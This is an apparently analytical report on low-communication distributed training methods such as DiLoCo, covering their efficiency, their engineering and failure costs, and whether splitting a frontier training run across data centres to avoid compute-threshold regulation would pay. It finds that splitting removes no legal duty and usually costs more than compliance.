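### What Streaming DiLoCo adds

DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H, but the sites still send the entire model in one burst and wait for it to arrive. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to avoid this.

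They first divided the model into fragments of three layers each and staggered the exchanges. Each fragment still trains for H steps between exchanges, but the sites never send more than a small part of the model at once. A 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers has 36 fragments, so at H = 100 the sites exchange one every two or three steps.

The second change lets a site continue training while a fragment is being sent. A few steps later, the site receives the shared version and blends it with its own, which has kept changing. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to ten steps worsened results by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend no more than five steps, because longer delays save hardly any more time.

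Finally, the sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. They still calculate at higher precision, and the researchers found no sign that the compression harmed the model. At 4 bits, the 200 gigabytes in the earlier example shrink to 50, and the exchange takes four seconds even without overlap.

Douillard and colleagues simulated the link speed needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time. These are their results for a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100 (except in data-parallel training) and steps of 4.9 seconds:

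| Method | Link speed needed (gigabits a second) |
|---|---|
| Data-parallel training | 390.7 |
| DiLoCo | 49.4 |
| DiLoCo with fragments | 11.0 |
| Fragments and overlap | 5.2 |
| Fragments, overlap and 4-bit exchange | 1.1 |

The simulation covers only the links between data centres and assumes that nothing breaks. Even if the real requirement were ten times higher, the last method would need only 11 gigabits a second.

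DiLoCo also needs two-thirds more memory than ordinary training, because each site has to store the shared parameters and the momentum. With fragments, a site can keep most of this data in cheaper memory outside the chips, which reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2% for a model of this size.

The three changes are not independent. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports using the overlap without the fragments to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training diverged (the model got worse instead of better) after about 900 steps at H = 100 and about 500 steps at H = 30. A developer that adopted only part of the method could lose far more than a few percent. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer variant that also lets the remaining sites continue when one fails.

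### Waiting and drift

A split run loses efficiency in two ways, and η is the product of the two resulting factors:

η = u × q

The first factor, u, is the share of time the chips spend computing. The second, q, is the compute a single site would need to reach a given quality, divided by the compute the split run needs. If the chips compute 98% of the time and the split run needs 6% more compute for the same quality, then u is 0.98, q is 0.94 and their product, η, is 0.92.

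Better links, compression and overlap all improve u but do little for q, which falls because the copies of the model drift apart. Each copy trains on different data and moves towards a slightly different solution, and averaging these solutions usually gives a slightly worse model than training a single copy on all the data from the start. Douillard and colleagues found that the changes made at different sites pointed in almost unrelated directions for most of the training. A developer with fast links can reduce drift by exchanging results more often, though this increases traffic.

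Experiments report drift as a difference in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Converting that into compute requires a curve that relates the two. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted such a curve for data-parallel training:

loss ≈ 18.129 × N^−0.0953

N is the number of parameters. Charles and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with twice the parameters also saw twice the data and took four times the compute. Compute therefore grows with the square of N, and the curve implies that:

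extra compute needed = (loss of split run ÷ loss at one site)^21 − 1

The exponent is 2 divided by 0.0953, or about 21. By this formula, making up for a loss that is 0.1% higher takes about 2% more compute, and making up for one that is 1% higher takes about 23% more. The formula may understate the extra compute that splitting requires, because the largest models in the study improved more slowly than the curve predicted. Between 4 and 10 billion parameters, the exponent was closer to 30, so making up for a 0.1% gap takes about 3% more compute.

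### What the experiments measured

The original DiLoCo experiment, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers first trained a model with 150 million parameters in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then trained eight copies of it for another 64,000 steps, and the copies exchanged results every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same compute and a batch (the amount of data processed in each step) eight times as large reached 15.30.

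This comparison favors splitting, because very large batches make ordinary training less efficient. A run that spent the same compute on eight times as many steps with the normal batch reached a lower perplexity of 14.72. That run took eight times as long, so it was not a practical alternative, but it shows that the eight copies did not use their compute especially well. In the main setting, where each site had a different kind of data, going from 8 to 64 copies used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

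Charles and colleagues compared split runs with ordinary training more carefully, using the same amount of data for both in every comparison. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies and H = 30, and searched for the best settings for each combination. They used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters, which they trained with up to four copies.

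The table sets some of their results beside those for Streaming DiLoCo. Only the percentages are comparable between the two studies.

| Study | Parameters | Copies | H | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 2 | 30 | 2.326 | 2.323 | −0.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 4 | 30 | 2.326 | 2.332 | +0.3% |
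| Charles and colleagues | 2.4 billion | 8 | 30 | 2.326 | 2.351 | +1.1% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 | 30 | 2.090 | 2.086 | −0.2% |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | 2.090 | 2.096 | +0.3% |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 30 | 2.49 | 2.48 | −0.4% |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 4 | 30 | 2.49 | 2.50 | +0.4% |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 4 | 100 | 2.49 | 2.53 | +1.6% |
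| Streaming DiLoCo | 4 billion | 2 | 100 | 2.25 | 2.26 | +0.4% |

More copies make the result worse. At 2.4 billion parameters, the 1.1% gap for eight copies corresponds to about 25% more compute. Less frequent exchanges also make the result worse, especially with four copies. The Streaming DiLoCo figures are given to only two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 between them could be mostly rounding.

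The effect of model size is less clear. With four copies, the gap in the scaling study shrank from 2.0% at 35 million parameters to 0.5% at 1.3 billion and 0.26% at 2.4 billion, but then stopped shrinking, at 0.27% for 4 billion and 0.29% for 10 billion. (The study prints 0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match its own loss figures.) Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. However, drift between four copies may never disappear entirely, or the predicted settings for the two largest models may have been slightly wrong. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that the gap falls to zero at frontier scale.

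With two copies, the split run beat ordinary training from 2.4 billion parameters upwards because of the outer update, which a developer can also use at a single site. Counting this advantage as a benefit of splitting would misleadingly put q above 1. Charles and colleagues tested DiLoCo with one copy, which amounts to ordinary training plus an occasional momentum update. At 10 billion parameters it reached a loss of 2.086, the same as with two copies. Splitting between two sites therefore made no measurable difference compared with the best method available at one site.

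Splitting training across four copies looks worse in this fairer comparison. The gap at 10 billion parameters rises from 0.29% to 0.48%. Four copies need about 6% to 9% more compute than ordinary training, depending on which exponent applies, and about 11% to 15% more than the one-copy version.

DiLoCo handles large batches better than data-parallel training does, which matters at the frontier because a developer needs large batches to keep 100,000 chips busy. The experiments understate this advantage because they let each method use its best batch size. But a developer could get much of the same benefit without splitting the run, since the one-copy version also handles large batches well.

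Frontier models also train on more data per parameter than most of these test models. A 500-billion-parameter version of the example run would use about 66 tokens per parameter, more than three times the ratio in the scaling study's main experiments. Charles and colleagues tested up to 16 times their usual amount of data and found much the same pattern. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with Streaming DiLoCo and H = 100. Two copies matched ordinary training, at a loss of 2.45, while four copies did slightly worse, at 2.47.

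Closing even this 0.02 gap would take roughly 30% more data, based on ordinary training, which needed 150 billion additional tokens to get from 2.52 to 2.45. The 30% is very approximate because the figures are rounded, and part of the gap is probably due to the four-copy run's larger batch and half as many steps. The result is still a reason to avoid combining four sites with infrequent exchanges.

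### Covenant-72B and the missing evidence

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest public training run over slow links, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants joined over the ordinary internet, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and a blockchain system rewarded them for useful work. At most 20 contributed to any round, and the average was 16.9. They exchanged results every 30 steps using SparseLoCo, a method related to DiLoCo that sends only the largest changes, at 2 bits each, and carries the rest over to later rounds. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller.

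Covenant-72B's chips trained for 20 minutes in each round and then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, so u, the share of time spent training, was about 94.5%. Participants needed download speeds of only 500 megabits a second and upload speeds of 110. INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way, spent 8.3 minutes on communication for every 38 minutes of training, so its u was about 82%. Covenant-72B spent a much smaller share of its time on communication even though it was seven times larger. Large sites with private links a thousand times faster should be able to achieve a higher u, although they would also have far more computing power to keep in use.

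The run provides much less evidence about q, because nobody trained the same model on the same data at a single site. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that other developers had trained in conventional clusters. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.5% for LLM360 K2 and 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

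Lidin and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to differences in the three models' data and training methods, not to the slow links. That is plausible, but the same differences could also explain the higher scores. A better dataset could easily hide a 10% or 20% loss of training efficiency. The comparison shows that a split run can produce a competent model of this size, but not how much compute the split wasted.

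Covenant-72B took about 4.8×10^23 operations, using the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens. That is roughly 20 times below the European threshold and 200 times below the Californian one. The run would have cost about $660,000 in chip time at the example's prices. The controlled experiments are even smaller, with the 10-billion-parameter models in the scaling study taking about 1.2×10^22 operations each, about 8,000 times less than the example run.

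No larger public run of this kind seems to have followed by early December 2026. Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues described in July, used about 2.6×10^22 operations. It trained for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional cluster of H100s. Each machine held only one part of the model, so intermediate results had to cross the internet constantly. The 63% figure is therefore a poor guide to training across a few large data centres, each of which could hold a complete copy of the model.

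OpenAI and Google may know how much efficiency they lost by splitting the training of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across sites, but there appears to be no public comparison with a single-site run.

### A range for η across a few large sites

For two to four large sites, a reasonable range for η is 0.85 to 0.98. It assumes links of around 100 gigabits a second, compression, some overlap and an exchange about every 30 steps. Under those conditions, u should be about 0.98. Most of the range comes from q:

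| Sites | Share of time computing (u) | Learning efficiency (q) | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.98 | About 1 | 0.98 |
| Four, compared with ordinary training at one site | 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Four, compared with the best tested method at one site | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.88 |

The figure for two sites is less reliable because it depends on a tie between two 10-billion-parameter models, and a difference of 0.001 in loss would change q by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. The Streaming DiLoCo result at 4 billion parameters, with two copies and H = 100, would put q nearer 0.9 if the gap of 0.01 in loss is real. A sensible single working figure is 0.92, which lies in the middle of the range and allows for some drift even with two sites.

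The results at 2.4 billion parameters suggest that η could easily be below 0.80 with eight sites. A developer that split its run across many small sites would therefore pay considerably more than one that used two large sites. Slow links would lower η further, because the developer would have to either wait longer or exchange results less often.

The extrapolation to 10^26 operations could be wrong in either direction. Infrequent exchanges have mostly hurt larger models less, and a frontier developer could do more tuning than was done in the academic and industrial experiments. But making up a small difference in loss seems to take more compute as models grow, and settings that work at 10 billion parameters may not work at 500 billion. A cautious developer might plan for an efficiency of 0.80 until it had run its own trials. The example run would then take 36 days, compared with 34 at 0.85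 and just under 30 at 0.98.

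## Engineering work and delay in a run spread over several sites

The efficiency factor covers only the chip time that a split run wastes. The developer also has to connect the sites, adapt its training software and keep everything running for a month. For the example run, this work might cost around $20 million if the developer can lease existing fibre. Delay could cost much more, because 100,000 idle chips at $2 an hour cost $4.8 million a day.

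### Links between the sites

The most detailed public costing is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a 2025 study of a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run. Epoch AI spread the run over 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and joined them in a ring with 4,800 km of private fibre. The run would take 100 days and use 5×10^28 operations, 500 times as many as the example run.

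The sites in this study exchange gradients after every step, as in conventional training. The model has 72 trillion parameters, so at 16 bits each, an exchange moves about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). This takes about 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits a second, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel round the ring. Each training step takes 4.8 seconds, so even if the chips stopped computing during every exchange, the run would take at most 5% longer, or five extra days.

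| Part of the network | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying and buying the fibre | About $60,000 per km for 4,800 km | $290 million |
| Switches | About 240 per site at roughly $20,000 each | $120 million |
| Total | | $410 million |

The network adds less than 1% to the $90 billion cost of constructing the data centres, and the servers would cost another $150 billion.

Cabling costs proportionally more for a smaller cluster, because most of the money pays for digging. At Epoch AI's rate of $53,000 per km, burying a new cable between two sites 1,000 km apart would cost $53 million, more than a third of the cost of the example run's chip time. Extra capacity adds little to the cost of the cable. If the example run trains a model with 500 billion parameters in ten-second steps, a link of 16 terabits (16,000 gigabits) a second would keep the added time to 5%. In Epoch AI's design, one pair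 of fibre strands carries 51 terabits a second and costs $57 per km. Amplifiers, which Epoch AI left out of its total, would add at most $1 million.

A cable also lasts much longer than one training run, so a developer could spread its cost over many runs. Leasing strands in an existing cable would avoid the digging.

A link this fast also removes most of the need for low-communication training. Sites that exchange gradients at every step keep identical copies of the model, so they lose only the time spent waiting for the exchange, and η would be at least 0.95. DiLoCo is more useful to a developer that can't get such a link or doesn't want to pay for one.

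### Data, checkpoints and unequal sites

Copying files between sites takes little time. The example run's 33 trillion tokens would fill about 132 terabytes at four bytes per token, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in three hours, and each site needs only its own share. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the training algorithm's internal state, would be about 6 terabytes at 12 bytes per parameter and take eight minutes to send over the same link.

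Keeping the copies consistent is harder because sites that work independently reach different steps at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a Google system that attaches a record of each part's progress to every message. The software uses these records to assemble a coherent checkpoint and to replay a run when engineers need to trace a fault. Conventional training needs much less of this tracking, since every chip is always at the same step.

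Scheduling is simple if the sites differ only in size. A site with 60,000 chips can process 60% of each batch, and a site with 40,000 can process the rest. But speeds also change during a run. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day because midday heat slowed the chips, and that a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others.

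The Google team tested a more severe mismatch by training a small model, with 2 billion parameters, on eight groups of chips from two hardware generations. The slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18%, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. They compared three rules for combining the groups' work:

| Rule | Goodput | Average text score | Average image score |
|---|---|---|---|
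| Wait for all eight groups | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Continue as soon as one group is ready | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Continue after one group is ready and a short grace period has passed | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for every group wasted 16% of the cluster's time, which would cost about $770,000 a day in the example. Waiting for only one group kept the chips busy but produced a much worse model, because most updates used only a small part of the system. The grace period solved both problems, at least for a model this small.

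### Staff and full-scale tests

The rent of $2 per chip-hour already covers the building, the power and the technicians who replace broken parts, so a second site doesn't double those costs. The extra staff are mainly engineers who make the sites work together. Epoch AI lists checkpointing, scheduling and synchronisation among the tasks that become more complex. It also says that a developer building several sites has to find skilled workers in each place and deal with different permit rules.

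No developer appears to have published what this work costs. The following figures for two sites are assumptions, using the same $500,000 per specialist as the compliance estimates:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 people for six months | $5 million |
| Full-scale trial | The whole cluster for three days | $14.4 million |
| Total with leased fibre | Excluding the lease, for which no price is available | $19.4 million |

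The trial costs almost three times as much as the engineers. A developer can find many faults on a few hundred chips for much less money, but some problems take time or scale to appear. In the *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* experiment, training went wrong only after about 900 steps, which would be two and a half hours into the example run. Three days would cover about 26,000 steps.

These assumed figures could easily be too high. If the trial goes well, the developer can keep the training progress and count the three days towards the run. A new cluster at a single site needs trials too, so only the extra days count towards the cost of splitting. A company that had already trained across sites might need very few extra days.

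Epoch AI calls training over the public internet a "strictly harder engineering task" than training in one place, because connections are slow, devices are varied and unreliable, and participants may not trust each other. A developer that controls a few large data centres avoids the problem of trust and most of the problems with devices.

### Failures in large clusters

Meta's Llama 3 training run is the best-known record of how often large clusters break down. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance and updates, and it attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automated recovery still kept more than 90% of the training time effective, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

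At the same rate, the example cluster would have an unexpected interruption every half hour. Meta's later rate is somewhat lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on a cluster of about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that would mean one interruption every 50 minutes for 100,000 chips.

The number of failures matters less than how long each one stops the cluster. ByteDance recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips, yet training was effective 97% of the time. Meta's training was effective 95% to 97% of the time on its 32,000-chip cluster. At around 100,000 chips, conventional training was effective only 44% of the time, but a more fault-tolerant method cut the typical stall from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80%.

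At 44%, the example run would take 66 days and cost $316 million. At 80%, it would take 36 days and cost $174 million. This difference is far larger than the loss from DiLoCo, and it arises even if all the chips are in one place.

Splitting a run between two sites makes it depend on the cable connecting them. If the sites exchange gradients at every step and the cable fails, both have to stop, and each hour of repairs would cost $200,000 in idle chips.

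### How Decoupled DiLoCo contains a failure

Decoupled DiLoCo lets most of a cluster keep training while one part is broken. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. A learner can be a whole site or part of one. A central program, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, combines their work:

1. Each learner trains without waiting for the others and reports its progress after every step.
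2. When a fragment of the model is due for an exchange, the central program waits for a minimum number of learners, usually one, and then for a short grace period.
3. It collects the fragment from the learners that have reported and averages their changes. It gives each learner a weight equal to its tokens processed, multiplied by its tokens per step.
4. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment back, while the learners continue training.

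A learner that has processed half as many tokens as another in the same number of steps gets a quarter as much weight. A broken learner gets none, and after a long failure it copies the current state from a healthy learner before rejoining.

The Google team estimated the benefit by simulating failures in very large clusters. In this table, "elastic" training can continue on fewer chips after a failure, but the whole cluster has to stop briefly to reorganise.

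| Method | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional training | 72% | 27% |
| Elastic training | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 learners | 96% | 82% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% |

Google's announcement of the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, by Douillard (2026), compares 88% with 27%. Elastic training is the fairer baseline because large developers already use it, and it narrows the gap to 88% against 58%.

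The simulation assumes that each chip fails once a year on average. Meta's 419 interruptions amount to one per chip every 5.8 years, so the simulated hardware fails nearly six times as often. But the simulated clusters reorganise within tens of seconds, while Meta's stalls lasted minutes. The first assumption lowers the simulated goodput and the second raises it, so the table is a better guide to the pattern than to the goodput of any real cluster.

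The method did little visible harm to the models. After training on a trillion tokens with eight learners and the failure rate of 1.2 million chips, a model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8% on text tests and 58.6% on image tests. Elastic training without failures gave 70.1% and 58.7%. But test scores are a coarser measure than loss, so they could miss a small drop in efficiency. The largest dense model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, and the real experiments ran on thousands of chips, not millions.

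For the example run, a rise in goodput from 88% to 96% would save about $13 million. That could offset much of the efficiency lost to drift, but the saving doesn't depend on having separate sites, because a developer could get the same protection from four learners in one building, without the long-distance links.

### What a day of delay costs

A delay costs $4.8 million a day only if the chips are idle. If the whole cluster was idle for two weeks while engineers repaired the connection between sites, the developer would lose $67 million, nearly half the price of the run. It would lose much less if it used the chips for experiments in the meantime.

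A late release also postpones revenue, just as a delay caused by compliance work does. When a split run takes extra days because of a lower η, however, only the cost of the later release should be added, because the efficiency loss already includes the chip time for those days.

Waiting for a new site would take far longer than any of these delays. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data centre at about two years. A developer that wanted to split a run soon would need existing sites.

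### When a later run overtakes a slow one

A slow run also carries the risk that a competitor will start later, with better chips and methods, and finish first. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can last before this risk makes it a poor use of money.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline. If it starts early, its chips have more time to train. If it starts late, the same money buys better chips. When performance per dollar grows at a rate g, a run of length T yields an amount of compute proportional to:

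T × e^(−g × T)

This is largest when T = 1/g. A developer planning a longer run would get more compute by waiting and starting later. Better software and growing budgets also reward waiting, so the full formula is:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are for hardware, software and investment. Each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so something that doubles every year has a rate of 0.69.

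Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. The rate of software progress is less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that range from just under threefold to about fourfold a year. If software progress is threefold a year, the rates are 0.40 for hardware, 1.10 for software and 1.25 for investment. They add up to 2.75, so T is 0.36 years, or 4.4 months.

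| Factors included | Longest run, 2022 rates | Longest run, current rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Hardware and software | 1.2 years | 8 months |
| Hardware, software and investment | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |
| The same, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6 months |

The last row uses a longer equation that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. A developer that can add chips to a run already under way has less reason to wait for its budget to grow. For the same reason, Epoch AI left investment out of a later version of the analysis, which used a slower rate of hardware progress and gave 8.6 months.

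Epoch AI's range for the software rate is twofold to sixfold a year, which would put the 4.4-month figure between 3.5 and 5.1 months. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but Epoch AI found that hardware performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips came into use. Finally, the formula assumes that the developer buys its chips. A developer that rents them has more reason to wait and then use many chips for a short time.

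At an efficiency of 0.80, the example run would take 36 days, about a quarter of the 4.4-month limit. On a smaller cluster, the run could exceed the limit. With 25,000 chips, it would take 116 days at one site and 136 days if split at an efficiency of 0.85, just over the limit. With 10,000 chips, it would take nine and a half months at one site and more than eleven if split.

The same rates give a rough estimate of the loss from shorter delays. Hardware and software together improve by about 13% a month, so a competitor that starts a month later with the same budget can get 13% more useful training from it.

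### Developers that already train across sites

Some large developers have already accepted the extra engineering. Microsoft has connected a data centre near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and plans to add more sites. *Infinite scale* (Microsoft, 2025) gives the limits on power and space at a single facility as the reason.

Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes 120,000 miles of fast, dedicated fibre, some of it new and some bought years earlier. Microsoft wants the sites to work together on a single training job in nearly real time, which resembles Epoch AI's 23-site design much more than DiLoCo. Microsoft doesn't give the speed of the link or name a model trained across both sites, so this is better evidence of investment than of results.

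Microsoft says OpenAI uses the network but does not name the models OpenAI trains on it. Other evidence is indirect. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis infers from the two companies' actions that they know how to train across data centres, and says that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. OpenAI does not appear to have described the links it used for GPT-4.5.

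Google has said more about its research than about its main models. Douillard reports that his team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and that training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronisation. Such links are relatively easy to get without building a new network. In the team's simulations, eight data centres required links of 0.84 gigabits a second with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 with conventional training.

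Epoch AI believes that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, perhaps on one campus, and that the buildings exchanged gradients at every step. Elsewhere, Epoch AI writes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. Neither account gives the speed of the links, and there is no public evidence that Google has trained a frontier model over slow ones.

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested conventional exchanges by training a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

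Several features of the electricity system favour smaller sites. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt, and can replace smaller customers more easily. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply 76 gigawatts to new data centres if those centres cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

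Even so, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because these are simpler to run and can support training methods that need constant communication. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, 15 times that of the example cluster. A developer with access to a site that size would not need to split a run of 10^26 operations for lack of power.

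## The two costs side by side

A developer with access to a large enough campus has no engineering reason to split a run of 10^26 operations, so one that splits it anyway must expect to gain by avoiding the law. But splitting doesn't remove any legal duty in Europe, California or New York, so it saves compliance costs only if the developer also breaks the law and nobody finds out. For the example run, the wasted chip time and engineering work of splitting would usually cost more than compliance, even before any fine. The two costs are much closer for a run near 10^25 operations.

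### Splitting does not remove the duty

The European threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a developer makes a model by merging or averaging weights, the compute used to train all of those weights counts. Sites in a DiLoCo run do something very similar, since each trains its own copy of the model and the outer update averages the results. A developer therefore couldn't argue that four sites had trained four smaller models.

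Splitting a training run across sites also wouldn't change whether a model meets California's definition of a frontier model. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, that definition is based on the number of operations and doesn't mention sites, clusters or who owns the chips. New York uses the same threshold. Location could have mattered only under the cluster test in the former federal rules, but the separate test for training runs would have covered a split run anyway.

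Concealing a run also puts a developer in a worse position than having the Commission designate its model on the basis of its abilities. After a designation, the duties start only when the Commission informs the developer, whereas for an unreported model above the threshold they apply from the moment the model crossed it.

The developer would also have to hide the scale of training for as long as it had customers, because most of the documents are due when the model goes on sale. A very capable model from a company that had notified nobody would raise questions, and the Commission can now evaluate models itself. A developer that kept the model in-house would attract less attention but would earn nothing from selling access.

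### The comparison as an inequality

Splitting a run to avoid compliance makes financial sense only if:

(1/η − 1) × K + E + D + P < A + S

The left side is what the developer pays for splitting, and the right side is what it gains:

- K is the cost of the chip time at one site, and η is the efficiency factor;
- E is the extra engineering, including trials;
- D is the cost of delay;
- P is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size;
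- A is the incremental compliance cost the developer avoids;
- S is what secrecy itself is worth to the developer.

A split run needs K ÷ η of chip time to match a run that costs K at one site, so the first term, the extra cost, is K ÷ η − K. At an efficiency of 0.90, the developer has to buy 11.1% more chip time, because the additional chips also work at 90%. For the example run, where K is $139 million, this adds $15.4 million.

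| Efficiency factor (η) | Cost of the lost efficiency | Multiple of the $1.5 million compliance case | Multiple of the $15 million case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $2.8 million | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | $7.3 million | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.92 | $12.1 million | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.90 | $15.4 million | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | $24.5 million | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | $34.7 million | 23.1 | 2.3 |

Even splitting a run between two well-connected sites, at an efficiency of 0.98, would waste nearly twice what compliance costs in the middle case. In the high case, the lost efficiency alone would cost more than compliance only if efficiency fell below about 0.90, the point at which the waste reaches $15 million.

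The break-even point is η = K ÷ (K + A), which is 0.989 in the middle case. It rises to 0.9996 for a developer that objects only to the compute report, which costs $50,000 a year. No published experiment is precise enough to show that a split run loses so little.

These figures use the example's rent of $2 per chip-hour. At October's price of $2.74 for completed rentals, K would be $190 million and a 10% loss would cost $21 million, while the cost of compliance would stay the same.

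### Adding engineering and delay

Lost efficiency is only part of the bill. Three versions of the split run show how much the other items matter:

| | Favourable | Central | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency factor | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Lost efficiency | $2.8 million | $12.1 million | $34.7 million |
| Engineers | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Full-scale trial | Nothing, because the training progress is kept | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |
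| Idle chips | None | None | $33.6 million (one week) |
| Total | $7.8 million | $31.5 million | $87.7 million |

None of the totals includes leased fibre, a later release or a penalty. Subtracting them from the three compliance cases gives the developer's net gain or loss from splitting:

| Compliance cost avoided | Favourable split | Central split | Cautious split |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 (report only) | −$7.8 million | −$31.4 million | −$87.7 million |
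| $1.5 million (report and duties) | −$6.3 million | −$30.0 million | −$86.2 million |
| $15 million (high case) | +$7.2 million | −$16.5 million | −$72.7 million |

Splitting costs less than reporting in one of the nine combinations. That combination requires a developer that must hire 30 people to comply but has enough experience with multi-site training for its trial to succeed at the first attempt. This is an odd pairing, because a laboratory with that much experience usually has a safety team already.

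Secrecy would have to be worth a great deal to change the other eight. In the central split with the middle compliance case, S would have to exceed $30 million, even before counting any fine. The short European notice reveals little that could be worth that much. The technical documentation is more sensitive, but the European Commission has to protect trade secrets in what it collects. A developer could still fear a leak, but avoiding that small chance of losing a training method would mean a certain loss of chip time and having to trust everyone who worked on the secret run.

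Splitting a run to avoid the law's evaluations might not save a developer any time. Suppose the evaluations delayed a release by two weeks, postponing $38 million in revenue, and a tenth of it was never recovered. That $3.8 million loss would belong in A. But at an efficiency of 0.92 and with no extra chips, splitting would delay the example run by two and a half days, and getting the sites to work together could easily take the rest of the two weeks.

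### Smaller and larger runs

The cost of lost efficiency rises in proportion to the size of the run, while compliance costs rise slowly. The last column of this table uses The Future Society's estimates for the first two rows and extrapolates the third from their growth rate of 44% per tenfold increase.

| Training compute | Chip time | Cost of a 5% loss | Cost of a 10% loss | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
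| 10^25 | $13.9 million | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 10^26 | $139 million | $7.3 million | $15.4 million | $1.5 million |
| 10^27 | $1.39 billion | $73 million | $154 million | $2.2 million |

At 10^25 operations, a 5% efficiency loss costs less than compliance, and the two costs are equal at an efficiency of about 0.93. The published experiments don't show whether a real run would fall above or below that figure, so the comparison depends on the other costs, and engineering probably decides it. Two specialists working for six months cost $500,000, which together with a 5% loss comes to more than $1.2 million. The 20 engineers assumed for the example run would cost $5 million alone. A smaller cluster would need fewer engineers, but hardly as few as two, because its software has to solve the same problems.

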